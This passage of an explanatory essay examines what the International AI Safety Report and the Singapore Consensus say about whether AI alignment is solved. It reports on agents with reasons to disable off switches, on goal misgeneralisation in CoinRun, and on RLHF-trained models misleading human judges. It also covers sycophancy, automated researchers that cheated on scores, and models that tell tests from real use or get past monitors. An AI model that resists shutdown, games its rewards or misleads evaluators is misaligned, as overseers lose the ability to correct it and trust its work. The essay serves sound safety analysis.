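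For this to be a problem, the agent only needs to predict that it can't finish its task after someone has shut it down. It doesn't need to fear death or want power. In a simplified case, again with invented numbers, an agent scores 10 points for finishing a task and nothing otherwise. It estimates a 30% chance that its supervisor will stop it first. It can expect 7 points on average if it leaves the off switch alone, and 10 if it disables the switch.

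The developer might try to fix this by giving the agent points when someone shuts it down. If she gives it 5, its average rises to 8.5, so it still does better by disabling the switch. If she gives it 12, it does best by getting itself shut down, perhaps by misbehaving. At exactly 10, it has no reason to prefer either outcome, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to make sure any new agent it creates has one.

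Changing the agent's goal raises the same problem. An agent that judges everything by its current goal will usually expect a version of itself with a different goal to make less progress towards the current one. Researchers therefore also study whether systems that modify themselves would keep their original goals.

An assistance game gives the agent some reason to accept correction. If the agent is unsure what people want, a supervisor reaching for the off switch is evidence that it has made a mistake. That reason gets weaker as the agent becomes more certain of what people want, even if it's wrong.

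These arguments are about an idealised agent that consistently pursues a goal. Tegmark and colleagues say that the behaviour of real AI systems is sometimes, but not always, consistent with coherent principles. Developers can't assume, given these arguments, that a capable agent will accept correction, but they also can't tell from them how often a particular model would resist, which is why the Consensus calls for experiments as well as theory.

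### Guardrails without goals of their own

Another option is non-agentic AI, which the 2026 Report also lists as a remedy. Tegmark and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. Their main example, "Scientist AI", proposed by Bengio and others, would estimate the probability that an action violates any plausible interpretation of the safety rules.

For example, an agent that has to free up space on a company's server without deleting important records might propose deleting some old invoices. The chance that this breaks the rule may be 1% if "important" means files that people are using now, but 60% if it includes anything a tax inspector might want. The guardrail would use the higher figure and block the deletion, so nobody has to decide in advance exactly what "important" means.

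The guardrail needs good probability estimates, even for actions nobody has tried before. It also has to consider the interpretation that people will turn out to care about, but not so many interpretations that it blocks almost every action. Tegmark and colleagues say some approaches could guarantee, within known margins of error, that the guardrail identifies unsafe actions. That would be a major advance on current monitors, but for now it's a research aim.

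### Does a controller have to be as complex as what it controls?

The 2025 edition twice uses an argument from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The argument is based on the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. Tegmark and colleagues take this law to mean that safety guarantees generally require a control system at least as complex as the system it controls. They then apply it to human overseers, who think slowly and make mistakes, and conclude that there are natural limits to what people could control, even with help from AI.

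Taken literally, the argument from Ashby's law would rule out much of the research that the same section recommends, because scalable oversight is meant to let less capable systems control more capable ones.

Variety is the number of different states that something can be in. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) explains that if a system has ten states, its controller must be able to respond appropriately to each of them. In a greenhouse, for example, eight kinds of weather might affect the temperature, while the gardener has only two settings for the windows. Assume that, for each window setting, every kind of weather leads to a different temperature. The gardener then can't reduce the number of possible temperatures below four, because

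number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

The gardener could do better with a third or fourth window setting. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) states the law in terms of information. In those terms, she faces three bits of variety and can remove at most one.

The assumption about the weather is essential, because if opening the windows produced the same temperature in all eight kinds of weather, the gardener would need only one response. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) makes the general point that Ashby's law depends heavily on how he counts disturbances, and that real cases have to satisfy the same assumption for the law to apply. Many safety measures don't satisfy it. A closed door has far fewer states than a dog, but it keeps the dog off the sofa. Cutting the power stops a computer, whether it's running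 a calculator or the world's most advanced AI model.

Complexity also differs from variety. A chess program may contain millions of adjustable numbers, but in most positions it has only a few dozen legal moves. Someone who only needs to respond to its moves doesn't need to match everything inside the program. The 2014 paper cites Bar-Yam (2004) as treating variety as a synonym for complexity, and describes a "law of requisite complexity" as a generalisation of Ashby's law. The version in the Consensus is closer to this generalisation than to the original.

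But a simple control like cutting the power also stops everything useful that the AI system was doing. A company that wants its agent to keep working, and to stop only when it's about to do harm, has to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Ashby's law applies to some extent here, because the more kinds of action the agent can take, the more distinctions its overseers may need to make.

Overseers also need to act in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a controller can do from what it will do, and argues that only the second counts for Ashby's law. On this view, a person with an off switch isn't in control merely because she could press it. If an agent takes a thousand actions a minute and she checks one of them, she probably won't press it at the right moment.

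Conant and Ashby later argued that a good regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes both results in its discussion of the limits of AI control. They are a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise a system without understanding it at all, but a model can leave out a great deal. For example, a bank can stop customers from withdrawing more money than they have without knowing everything about them.

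Developers can also reduce the variety people have to deal with by giving an agent fewer permissions or using automated monitors to handle most cases. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes a version of this for businesses, in which machines handle the variety while people set the boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences. The difficulty is then checking that the monitors work.

Ashby's law is a good reason to doubt that people can closely supervise every action of a fast and versatile agent, but it doesn't show that people can't keep a more intelligent system within limits. Tegmark and colleagues qualify their claim with the word "generally" and say researchers still need to work out how to formulate the relevant measures.

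### What changed in the 2026 edition

Officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which helped to produce the Consensus, wrote in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that it was meant to be a "living document". The 2026 edition keeps most of the open problems but changes how it describes some of them:

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| State of the science | "does not fully cover all risks" | "does not adequately cover some severe risks" |
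| Title of the section on the hardest control problems | "AGI and ASI control problem" | "Controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems" |
| What such systems might do | "may actively and strategically attempt to undermine control mechanisms" | "may potentially attempt to undermine control mechanisms" |
| Disagreement between people | "fundamentally unsolvable" | "fundamentally unsolvable" |
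| Technical solutions | "necessary" but "not sufficient" | "far from sufficient" |

The sentence about the state of the science is more worrying in 2026 than it was in 2025. The 2025 wording could apply to medicine or aviation, because few fields of safety research fully cover all risks. The 2026 wording describes the existing science as inadequate for some severe risks. It also mentions "encouraging progress", so it doesn't mean that the science has got worse. The risks may have grown faster than the methods for dealing with them.

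The control section's emphasis has moved from what a superintelligence might do to what is going wrong in current tests. Its new title no longer mentions AGI or superintelligence, although both terms are still in the glossary, and its description of what future systems might do is slightly more cautious. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) says that AI behaviour that undermines control is already a major challenge for safety testing.

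The 2026 control section also drops, without explanation, the passage on corrigibility and both references to Ashby's law. The companion report on AI agents still covers the practical question of how to stop an agent, with "interruptibility" as one of its ten principles. But the theoretical argument for why an agent might resist correction appears only in the 2025 control section.

A new worry is that AI companies increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety tests. Casper and Mindermann warn that people may struggle to understand and check the resulting system of oversight. According to the control section, a core research gap is that nobody has verified that the AI overseers are aligned. In 2025, the Consensus discussed chains of AI overseers mainly as a research topic. A year later, companies were already relying on AI for some of this oversight, without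 a good way to know how reliable each step was.

The 2026 edition is also more critical of scalable oversight. It warns that the methods aren't uniquely useful for safety, and could increase risk if companies use them to build systems that people can't reliably monitor. *Confirmation bias* helps explain why. If a weaker system can accurately judge a stronger one, its feedback can also help improve the stronger system. A company could therefore describe the same research as safety work or as a way to make its models more capable. The 2026 edition calls research "safetywashing" if people justify it on safety grounds but it has no net safety benefit.

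To assess the risk of losing control, the 2025 edition suggested estimating how likely each of the most promising control strategies was to succeed. The 2026 edition puts more weight on experiments that track particular warning signs, such as whether a system can copy itself or resists shutdown, but describes this kind of risk assessment as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. It also adds that people could lose control gradually, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and political influence. Aligning each system with its owner might not prevent this, because every owner could get what they asked for while people as a whole lost influence.

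The Singapore Consensus gives guaranteed safety less attention than in 2025 in its chapter on development. The topic had its own section then but has become part of a short passage on quantitative verification, which says that current methods aren't common or practical for the most advanced systems. Other additions to the chapter concern problems that developers face now. A model is often more likely to comply with a harmful request when it works as an agent than when it works as a chatbot, so good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to agents. The chapter also links specification failures to real harm, such as chatbots reinforcing vulnerable people's harmful beliefs.

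In 2025, societal resilience was a short part of the control chapter. It is now a separate fourth area that includes monitoring AI use across society and responding to accidents, both of which used to come under control. The control chapter is now narrower and mainly covers how to monitor and restrain AI systems themselves.

Casper and Mindermann, two of the contributors, say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Better alignment research would not have helped where a company already had a suitable safeguard and didn't apply it.

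## What experiments stand behind the claim?

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the two routes to misalignment with one experiment each. The agent that ignored a coin illustrates goal misgeneralisation, and the language models that became more convincing without becoming more accurate illustrate goal misspecification. These experiments date from 2021 and 2024, and the systems in them were far less capable than the ones companies sell today. Some more recent work suggests that developers can reduce many known failures quickly.

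### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. During training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

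The scoring rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted. But in training, getting the coin and running to the right always earned the same points, so the agent couldn't learn the difference from its score. It learned to run to the right, apparently because that was easier.

The agent hadn't become clumsy either, because it still dodged enemies on its way to the wrong place. This kind of failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, since an agent can use its skills to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two apart. They calculate how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal, averaged over the goals it might have:

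p(path | agent) = Σ p(path | goal) × p(goal)

They then do the same for simple routines that have no goal. If the agent earns few points, but a goal explains its path better than a routine does, it has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent. For the path of an agent that got stuck, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complicated environments, so developers can't simply run it on a chatbot.

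Bengio and colleagues write that the agent went to the coin's original location, but another test suggests it had learned to keep going right rather than to stop where the coin used to be. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The training method also used a component that estimates how many points each situation is worth, and it gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The two parts of the system had learned different wrong lessons, so it's hard to say what the agent's goal was, even in such a simple game.

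Langosco and colleagues found similar problems in other games. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, because its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. Another agent earned points only for opening chests and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

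The coin agent did much better with more varied training, even when only 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could later find them anywhere. But these researchers knew what to vary because they had created the problem themselves.

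An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it. According to *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper, subtitled "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", introduced a training method that raised the figure to 65.42%, a clear improvement, but the agent still missed the coin in about a third of levels.

Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its performance. But when they used the agent's internal state to decide when it should ask, it asked only after it had already made mistakes. They found signs that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. This makes it harder to find a wrong goal by looking inside a system, because the intended goal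 may not be represented there.

Variety still matters for language models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train better behaviour into other models. The improvement didn't generalise when the agents worked to improve a single safety benchmark, but it did when they had to improve several different benchmarks for the same failure.

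### Answers that convince without being correct

In the coin experiment the researchers could reward exactly what they wanted, but developers of language models often can't, because they depend on people's opinions of the answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when those opinions are sometimes wrong.

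The experiments used two kinds of task. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem. Answers to both could be checked reliably, because readers with no time limit had determined the right answers to the questions, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

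The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and compared them before and after reinforcement learning. They tried two ways of scoring answers to the questions, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to do this for code, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this substitute because people in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

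People then judged answers to 250 questions for each task. The 35 people who judged reading answers had three minutes per question, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes. The judges didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
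| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely changed. In the worst case the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, more than the 50% expected from guessing. For the last column, Wen and colleagues used only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't be due to a change in how many answers were wrong.

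The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazy. But the model's wrong programs had become harder to read and more likely to pass the tests people thought of. Its wrong answers about the passages were also more consistent and backed by more plausible made-up evidence.

In what may be the most useful part of the study, the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers instead. It became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem was mainly the feedback, not reinforcement learning itself. But this remedy requires correct answers, and developers use human opinions when they don't have those answers.

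Three minutes isn't long enough to read the whole passage carefully, and Wen and colleagues didn't test whether people with more time or skill would have done better. They point out that companies often collect feedback from anonymous users who spend even less time. Their result shows that ordinary training can make a model more misleading when nobody intends it to, but not how large the effect is in a current commercial model, which has had much more varied training.

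### Chatbots that agree with their users

Chatbots sometimes match their stated views to the user's, which researchers call sycophancy. Wen and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2023) as evidence that people approve such flawed answers. They also describe a model in that earlier work that became more sycophantic when its developers trained it to be helpful. That model could also mislead people, but when researchers tested this with human judges, they had told the model to mislead. Those tests are therefore weaker evidence about what a model does when nobody asks it to mislead.

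Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, automated part of the search for remedies by building an AI agent that reduces safety failures in language models with little human help. The agent lowered the rates of sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks, and did better than methods that don't adapt as they go.

Sycophancy was also one of the ten failures that Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied. Their automated researchers nearly always got the model to produce answers that weren't sycophantic and trained it on those. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents sometimes adjusted the model's internal activity to get cleaner examples. This helped, but sycophancy was hard to fix. In two runs with the full set of tools, the agents closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with an average of 85% for deception.

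A better score can also mislead. In one run, the agents had to propose more original methods. The best of these did at least as well as the usual approach on the sycophancy benchmarks, but worse in longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

### Do more capable systems exploit feedback more?

Sycophancy and false confidence can both be forms of reward hacking. In an older example, an AI steering a boat in a video game learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly because each hit earned points. Anyone watching could see that failure, but a wrong answer that convinces its judges is more serious because nobody may notice it.

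Bengio and colleagues cite studies by Pan and colleagues (2022), Perez and colleagues (2023), and Denison and colleagues (2024) as early evidence that more capable systems exploit their feedback more. Langosco and colleagues also cite the study by Pan and colleagues, to support the point that an agent with an imperfect goal may fail suddenly as it becomes more capable.

A plausible reason for this pattern is that finding a loophole takes skill. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their models on an automatic score meant to imitate people, not on the judges' own opinions. To mislead the judges, the models had to learn tricks that also worked outside training. A weaker model might exploit the score in a way that people would see through at once.

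Some of the evidence is less relevant to ordinary products. Wen and colleagues note that Denison and colleagues used rewards designed to be easy to exploit. That's a sensible way to test what a model can learn, but it doesn't show how often developers create such rewards by accident. Greater capability also doesn't have to lead to exploitation if the feedback is right. Its effect depends on whether developers can improve their feedback as fast as models get better at finding its flaws.

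Current models still exploit flawed scores. The automated researchers in the August 2026 study ran on Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, and a monitor found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. The study didn't compare agents of different ability, so these figures can't show whether cheating becomes more common as models improve. Other researchers have found that models sometimes behave differently in tests or get past monitors, which makes any such trend harder to measure.

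### Fixing failures that developers can measure

The August 2026 study is nevertheless the strongest evidence here that alignment research can make quick progress. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking and reward hacking. On each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw the score, and tried again.

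To measure progress, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Suppose a model answers 40 out of 100 questions dishonestly before training and 6 after. The training has closed 34/40 of the gap, or 85%. The researchers combined the results from several benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, so an agent couldn't do well by improving results on one benchmark and neglecting the rest. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another scored 60%, the square root of 0.9 × 0.4. A method that didn't help at all on one of them scored zero.

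The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Anthropic says they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never worked on, and were still effective on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

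The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human proposal for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But people had at most eight hours each and couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that AI agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

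Most of these experiments used models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. In separate week-long runs, agents also reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. In about 60 hours, it found roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

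This is a remarkable result for so little data, but the early version had already been trained on some data relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 also worked directly to improve the score the researchers used to compare the two models, so the score may overstate how well its method works. Even Anthropic's full training left more than a quarter of the gap open.

These findings deserve serious attention from anyone who thinks alignment is hopeless. They show that developers can make several kinds of bad behaviour much less common without an obvious loss of ability in their models. They also show that AI can speed up safety research, which weakens the argument that this research must always move at the speed of human researchers.

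The International AI Safety Report's claim is about whether developers can reliably produce the behaviour they want, and the study's results don't show that they can. A method can make dishonest answers much rarer without making a model safe for a job where one dishonest answer could do serious harm. The study also covers only failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or because they seemed too minor in weaker models. For those failures, an automated researcher has no score to improve.

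Another version of the study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. It drops the word "reliably" and describes the methods as "largely preserving" general ability, where the bolder version has "preserving". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, since the researchers tested only a few abilities. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

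### From present models to future ones

None of these experiments directly tests a system much more capable than the people who oversee it. The coin experiment used a small system, but one counterexample is enough to show that rewarding the right thing doesn't guarantee that a system will learn the right goal. The experiment can't show how often a future general-purpose model would learn a wrong goal, or how harmful that goal would be.

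It is just as hard to predict whether the repairs will work on future models. A method that works on a model 4.7 times larger may well work on the next one, especially if the two models learn in similar ways. It's less clear whether it would work on a model with new abilities, because that model might also fail in new ways. Chen and colleagues note that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Tests would then take so long that researchers could try far fewer ideas, and alignment might improve more slowly than other abilities.

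The experiments also depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Other readers had worked out the correct answers without a time limit, so Wen and colleagues could count the wrong answers that people accepted. The agents in the August study could improve a model because they could use benchmarks to measure whether its behaviour had got better. There might be no known right answer for a task like planning how to rebuild a country's power grid.

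Researchers try to imitate this situation by making the supervisor weaker. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The agents did better than human researchers, which suggests that AI could help develop methods for this kind of oversight. But people could still judge how well the agents had done, which they might not be able to do if the strong model were better than they are at the task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of what people will do once models become smarter than they are.

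Bengio and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence to say reliably whether or how the abilities and tendencies of today's systems would scale up to a loss of control. This limits what anyone can infer from the threatening chatbot, the coin agent or the successful repairs. A direct test would need the more capable system and a way to check its behaviour that didn't depend on people being able to judge all its work.

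## How strongly do the documents word the claim?

Someone who calls alignment unsolved could mean any of four things:

- No current method reliably makes an AI system behave as people intend.
- Nobody knows whether current lines of research will work for more capable systems.
- Current lines of research will fail for more capable systems.
- The problem has no solution.

Both editions of the Report and of the Consensus support the claim that present methods are unreliable. They also treat the prospects of current research as uncertain, though the 2026 Consensus does so only indirectly. None predicts that the research will fail or says that alignment is impossible.

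In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues call alignment an "open scientific problem", which fits this position well because an open problem may turn out to be solvable or impossible. Mathematicians call a problem open when nobody has settled it either way. Squaring the circle with ruler and compass was open for some two thousand years before Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it impossible in 1882, and Fermat's last theorem was open for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

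| Document | On present methods | On more capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Report (Bengio) | "unable to give guarantees of the form 'System X will not do Y'" | "unclear" whether scalable oversight can make models more trustworthy on hard problems |
| 2026 Report (Bengio and colleagues) | "cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended" | "unclear" whether existing research directions "will suffice" |
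| 2025 Consensus (Tegmark and colleagues) | science "does not fully cover all risks" | debate and similar methods "might not scale to superhuman systems" |
| 2026 Consensus | science "does not adequately cover some severe risks" | no direct forecast, but a call for more resistant methods |

Anyone who thinks it is unclear whether current research will be enough can't consistently predict that it won't be. For the same reason, an AI company can't quote the statement that this is unclear to support a promise that its research will succeed.

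### Passages that come close to "impossible"

The 2025 Report uses the word "impossible" about narrower matters than alignment. Bengio writes, for example, that it is "likely impossible to enumerate all possible real-world situations" in which a model might make a mistake. An engineer can't list every lorry that will cross a bridge either, but she can calculate how much weight the bridge will bear. Developers have no such calculation for a language model today, so being unable to list every situation matters a great deal. That doesn't show that they will never have such a calculation.

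He also says that modern systems "may be too complex to tractably make performance guarantees for". "Tractably" means with a realistic amount of work, so a guarantee might exist in principle but be too hard to find. Elsewhere he says that building systems with guaranteed safety is not possible "without significant technological advances", so he allows that such advances could make it possible.

Other researchers make a stronger claim about testing, which Bengio reports without adopting. They say it would be "difficult or impossible" to use tests to establish that an advanced agent is safe if the agent can make long-term plans and can tell a test from real use. By 2026, models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and Bengio and colleagues say that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.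 Such tasks fall well short of long-term planning, but both conditions were closer to being true, which can make the warning more serious even if its wording stays the same.

The passage closest to calling alignment itself impossible is about expressing human values in a form that training can use. Bengio leaves the question open, saying it's "not clear whether such specification is even possible". Even if it isn't, alignment might still be possible, because developers might not need a complete specification. Parents can bring up an honest child without writing down a full definition of honesty, and assistance games are an attempt to do something similar with AI.

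The Consensus does call one problem "fundamentally unsolvable", but that problem is disagreement between people about how AI should behave.

The 2026 Report also predicts in its executive summary that risk management measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents". This is a reason to prepare for accidents. The forecast is modest, because a few incidents would make it true, and it isn't a forecast that alignment research will fail.

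### How the authors limit their claims

A document can soften a finding by putting it in a subordinate clause. The best-known sentence of the 2026 chapter begins "While AI alignment in general remains an open scientific problem", which makes the finding background to the remedies that follow. The 2025 Consensus uses a similar construction in its opening paragraph, mentioning the gaps in the science in a clause beginning "Given that" and using the main clause to call for more investment in research. Neither construction makes the finding less certain. If anything, both treat it as something readers already accept, but readers are more likely to remember the main clause.

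The words "in general" also limit the 2026 sentence. That sentence can be true even if methods succeed with particular systems or kinds of behaviour, as when automated researchers later greatly reduced dishonest answers in small models.

"Unclear," by contrast, leaves open how likely something is. Bengio says it's "still unclear" whether interpretability methods will be useful enough to make a substantial difference to training and testing. People who put the chance at 10% and people who put it at 90% could both accept that sentence.

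Tegmark and colleagues write that debate "might not scale" to superhuman systems. This sounds more pessimistic than calling the outcome unclear, because it mentions only the bad outcome. But the claim is only slightly stronger, since it can be true even if debate might also scale.

Bengio also hedges the good news in the 2025 Report. He says that "nascent" training techniques that use AI to detect misleading behaviour "show promise". This wording leaves open whether the techniques will succeed.

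Bengio and colleagues write that researchers "cannot yet" reliably train AI systems to behave as intended. Literally, this means that nobody has managed it so far, but most people will also take "yet" to suggest that somebody eventually will. The sentence contains no evidence for that, and leaving out "yet" would make it more neutral.

The Consensus often words a deficiency as a research priority. The 2026 edition calls for evaluations that "still work even when a model can determine if it is being tested" (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which implies that some current evaluations fail in that situation. It also calls for alignment and control methods that are "more resistant" to behaviour that undermines control. This implies that existing methods aren't resistant enough, but the document never says how far short they fall.

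Listing problems this way can make very different ones look alike. The 2026 Consensus partly avoids this by describing how advanced some of the research is. For example, Bengio and colleagues call the science on AI-generated child sexual abuse material "comparatively mature" and say the main constraints include a lack of common standards and too little use of existing tools. For loss of control, they ask for new evaluations and for ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. A government that reads both entries can tell that getting companies to use existing tools could largely solve the first problem, while the second needs more research.

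### One sentence, word by word

The firmest statement in the 2025 Report is in its executive summary. After granting that there has been progress in training models to be safer, Bengio writes that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". Almost every word changes how much he is claiming:

| Words | Effect |
|---|---|
| "no" | Makes the claim universal, so a single reliable method would refute it |
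| "current" | Limits the claim to methods that existed when he wrote |
| "method" | Covers methods taken one at a time, and leaves open what several could do together |
| "can" | Concerns what methods are able to do, not how carefully companies use them |
| "reliably" | Allows for frequent success, without saying how frequent |
| "prevent" | Sets a higher standard than making something rarer |
| "even" | Suggests that other cases are harder still |
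| "overtly" | Picks out failures that are easy to recognise |
| "unsafe outputs" | Concerns what a model produces, not what goals it has |

"Reliably" is the vaguest word in the claim. One dangerous answer in every 10,000 might be acceptable in an app that suggests recipes but would be far too many in a chatbot that helps millions of people with chemistry. So two experts could agree on how often a method fails and still disagree on whether it's reliable.

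The word "even" strengthens the claim. It presents overtly unsafe outputs as the easy case, which implies that developers have less hope of preventing a subtle error or a well-hidden lie. Without "even" and "overtly", the sentence would cover all unsafe outputs, but readers wouldn't learn that methods fail on the obvious ones too.

A much stronger version would be "No method will ever prevent unsafe outputs." This drops the word "reliably" and covers future methods as well as current ones, so it claims that the problem has no solution rather than describing the state of the field. Supporting it would take something like a mathematical proof. A much weaker version would be "Current methods do not always prevent unsafe outputs." Someone who thought the problem was nearly solved could agree with that, because a single failure would make it true.

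Bengio comes close to the weaker version in section 3.2.1, where he writes that developers "have not always been able to prevent" well-known and overtly harmful behaviour. In the key points at the start of that section, they "struggle to prevent" it. The box at the start of section 3.4.1 is nearly identical to the executive summary but replaces "outputs" with "actions", a change that matters more for agents. Accurate quotes from these passages could therefore leave different impressions of how bad the problem is.

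### Summaries and chapters

The 2025 executive summary thus contains the strongest wording of the finding. But the sentence comes late, in the part on risk management, after entries on thirteen kinds of risk. In a shorter list of key findings before the summary, Bengio says only that the available methods "all have limitations", and includes "How can general-purpose AI be designed to behave reliably?" among the questions for researchers. A minister who stopped after this list would know that the question was open, but not that methods fail even on obvious cases. The conclusion of the 2025 Report returns to the milder statement about limitations.

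The 2025 summary leaves out the doubt about whether anyone can specify human values, which appears only in the body. That's a reasonable choice, because the doubt is more speculative than the failures researchers have already observed. But the omitted passage is the one that comes closest to questioning whether alignment is possible.

In the 2026 executive summary, Bengio and colleagues illustrate the "significant limitations" of safeguards with an example of misuse. Their discussion of reliability is closer to the claim about alignment. They say current techniques can reduce failures such as invented facts and flawed code, "but not to the level required in many high-stakes settings". This wording is more informative than "significant limitations" because it compares the methods with what people need from them.

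The word "alignment" doesn't appear in either of the Report's executive summaries or in any of its forewords. But the 2026 Consensus uses it in the heading of one of the three research priorities singled out in its executive summary. The documents differ partly because the Consensus is a list of research priorities.

### More capable or superhuman?

Most of these statements are about AI more capable than today's, but not necessarily superhuman. Bengio describes the 2025 Report's subject as the most advanced general-purpose AI of the time and future systems that might be more capable. He mentions artificial general intelligence in the introduction mainly to distinguish it from general-purpose AI.

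Superhuman systems are more prominent in the 2025 Consensus than in the Report. Tegmark and colleagues define artificial superintelligence, and their doubt about debate is explicitly about superhuman systems. They also set a lower threshold for artificial general intelligence, requiring AI that can do "most cognitive work as well as humans", while Bengio requires it to equal or surpass people on "all or almost all" cognitive tasks. A system that matched people on three-quarters of such tasks might qualify under the Consensus definition but not under the Report's, so quotations about artificial general intelligence from the two documents may refer to different systems.

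"More capable" covers everything from a company's next model to a superintelligence. The uncertainty therefore applies to systems that companies may sell within months, but the Report is weaker evidence about superintelligence in particular. Citing it as saying that scientists can't align superhuman AI narrows its subject and changes "unclear whether" to "can't".

### What a calibrated scale would add

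The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gives ordinary words fixed meanings. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. In 2021, for example, it said people had likely warmed the Earth's surface by 0.8 to 1.3°C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s. The IPCC also rates its confidence in findings from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. It can use this second scale when it has no probability to give.

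Neither introduction to the International AI Safety Report sets out a scale of this kind, and the report uses words such as "likely" in their everyday sense. Bengio explains in 2025 that a scientific consensus is still forming, so the experts often don't put forward confident views. He lists six signs of a good source, such as a clear account of its methods and limitations. These help a reader judge the research behind a finding, but not how sure the experts are of the finding.

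Bengio says that AI is "unlikely" to develop the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years unless progress is extremely rapid. One official might take "unlikely" to mean 2% and another 30%, so they could agree with the sentence but still disagree about whether to spend money on the risk.

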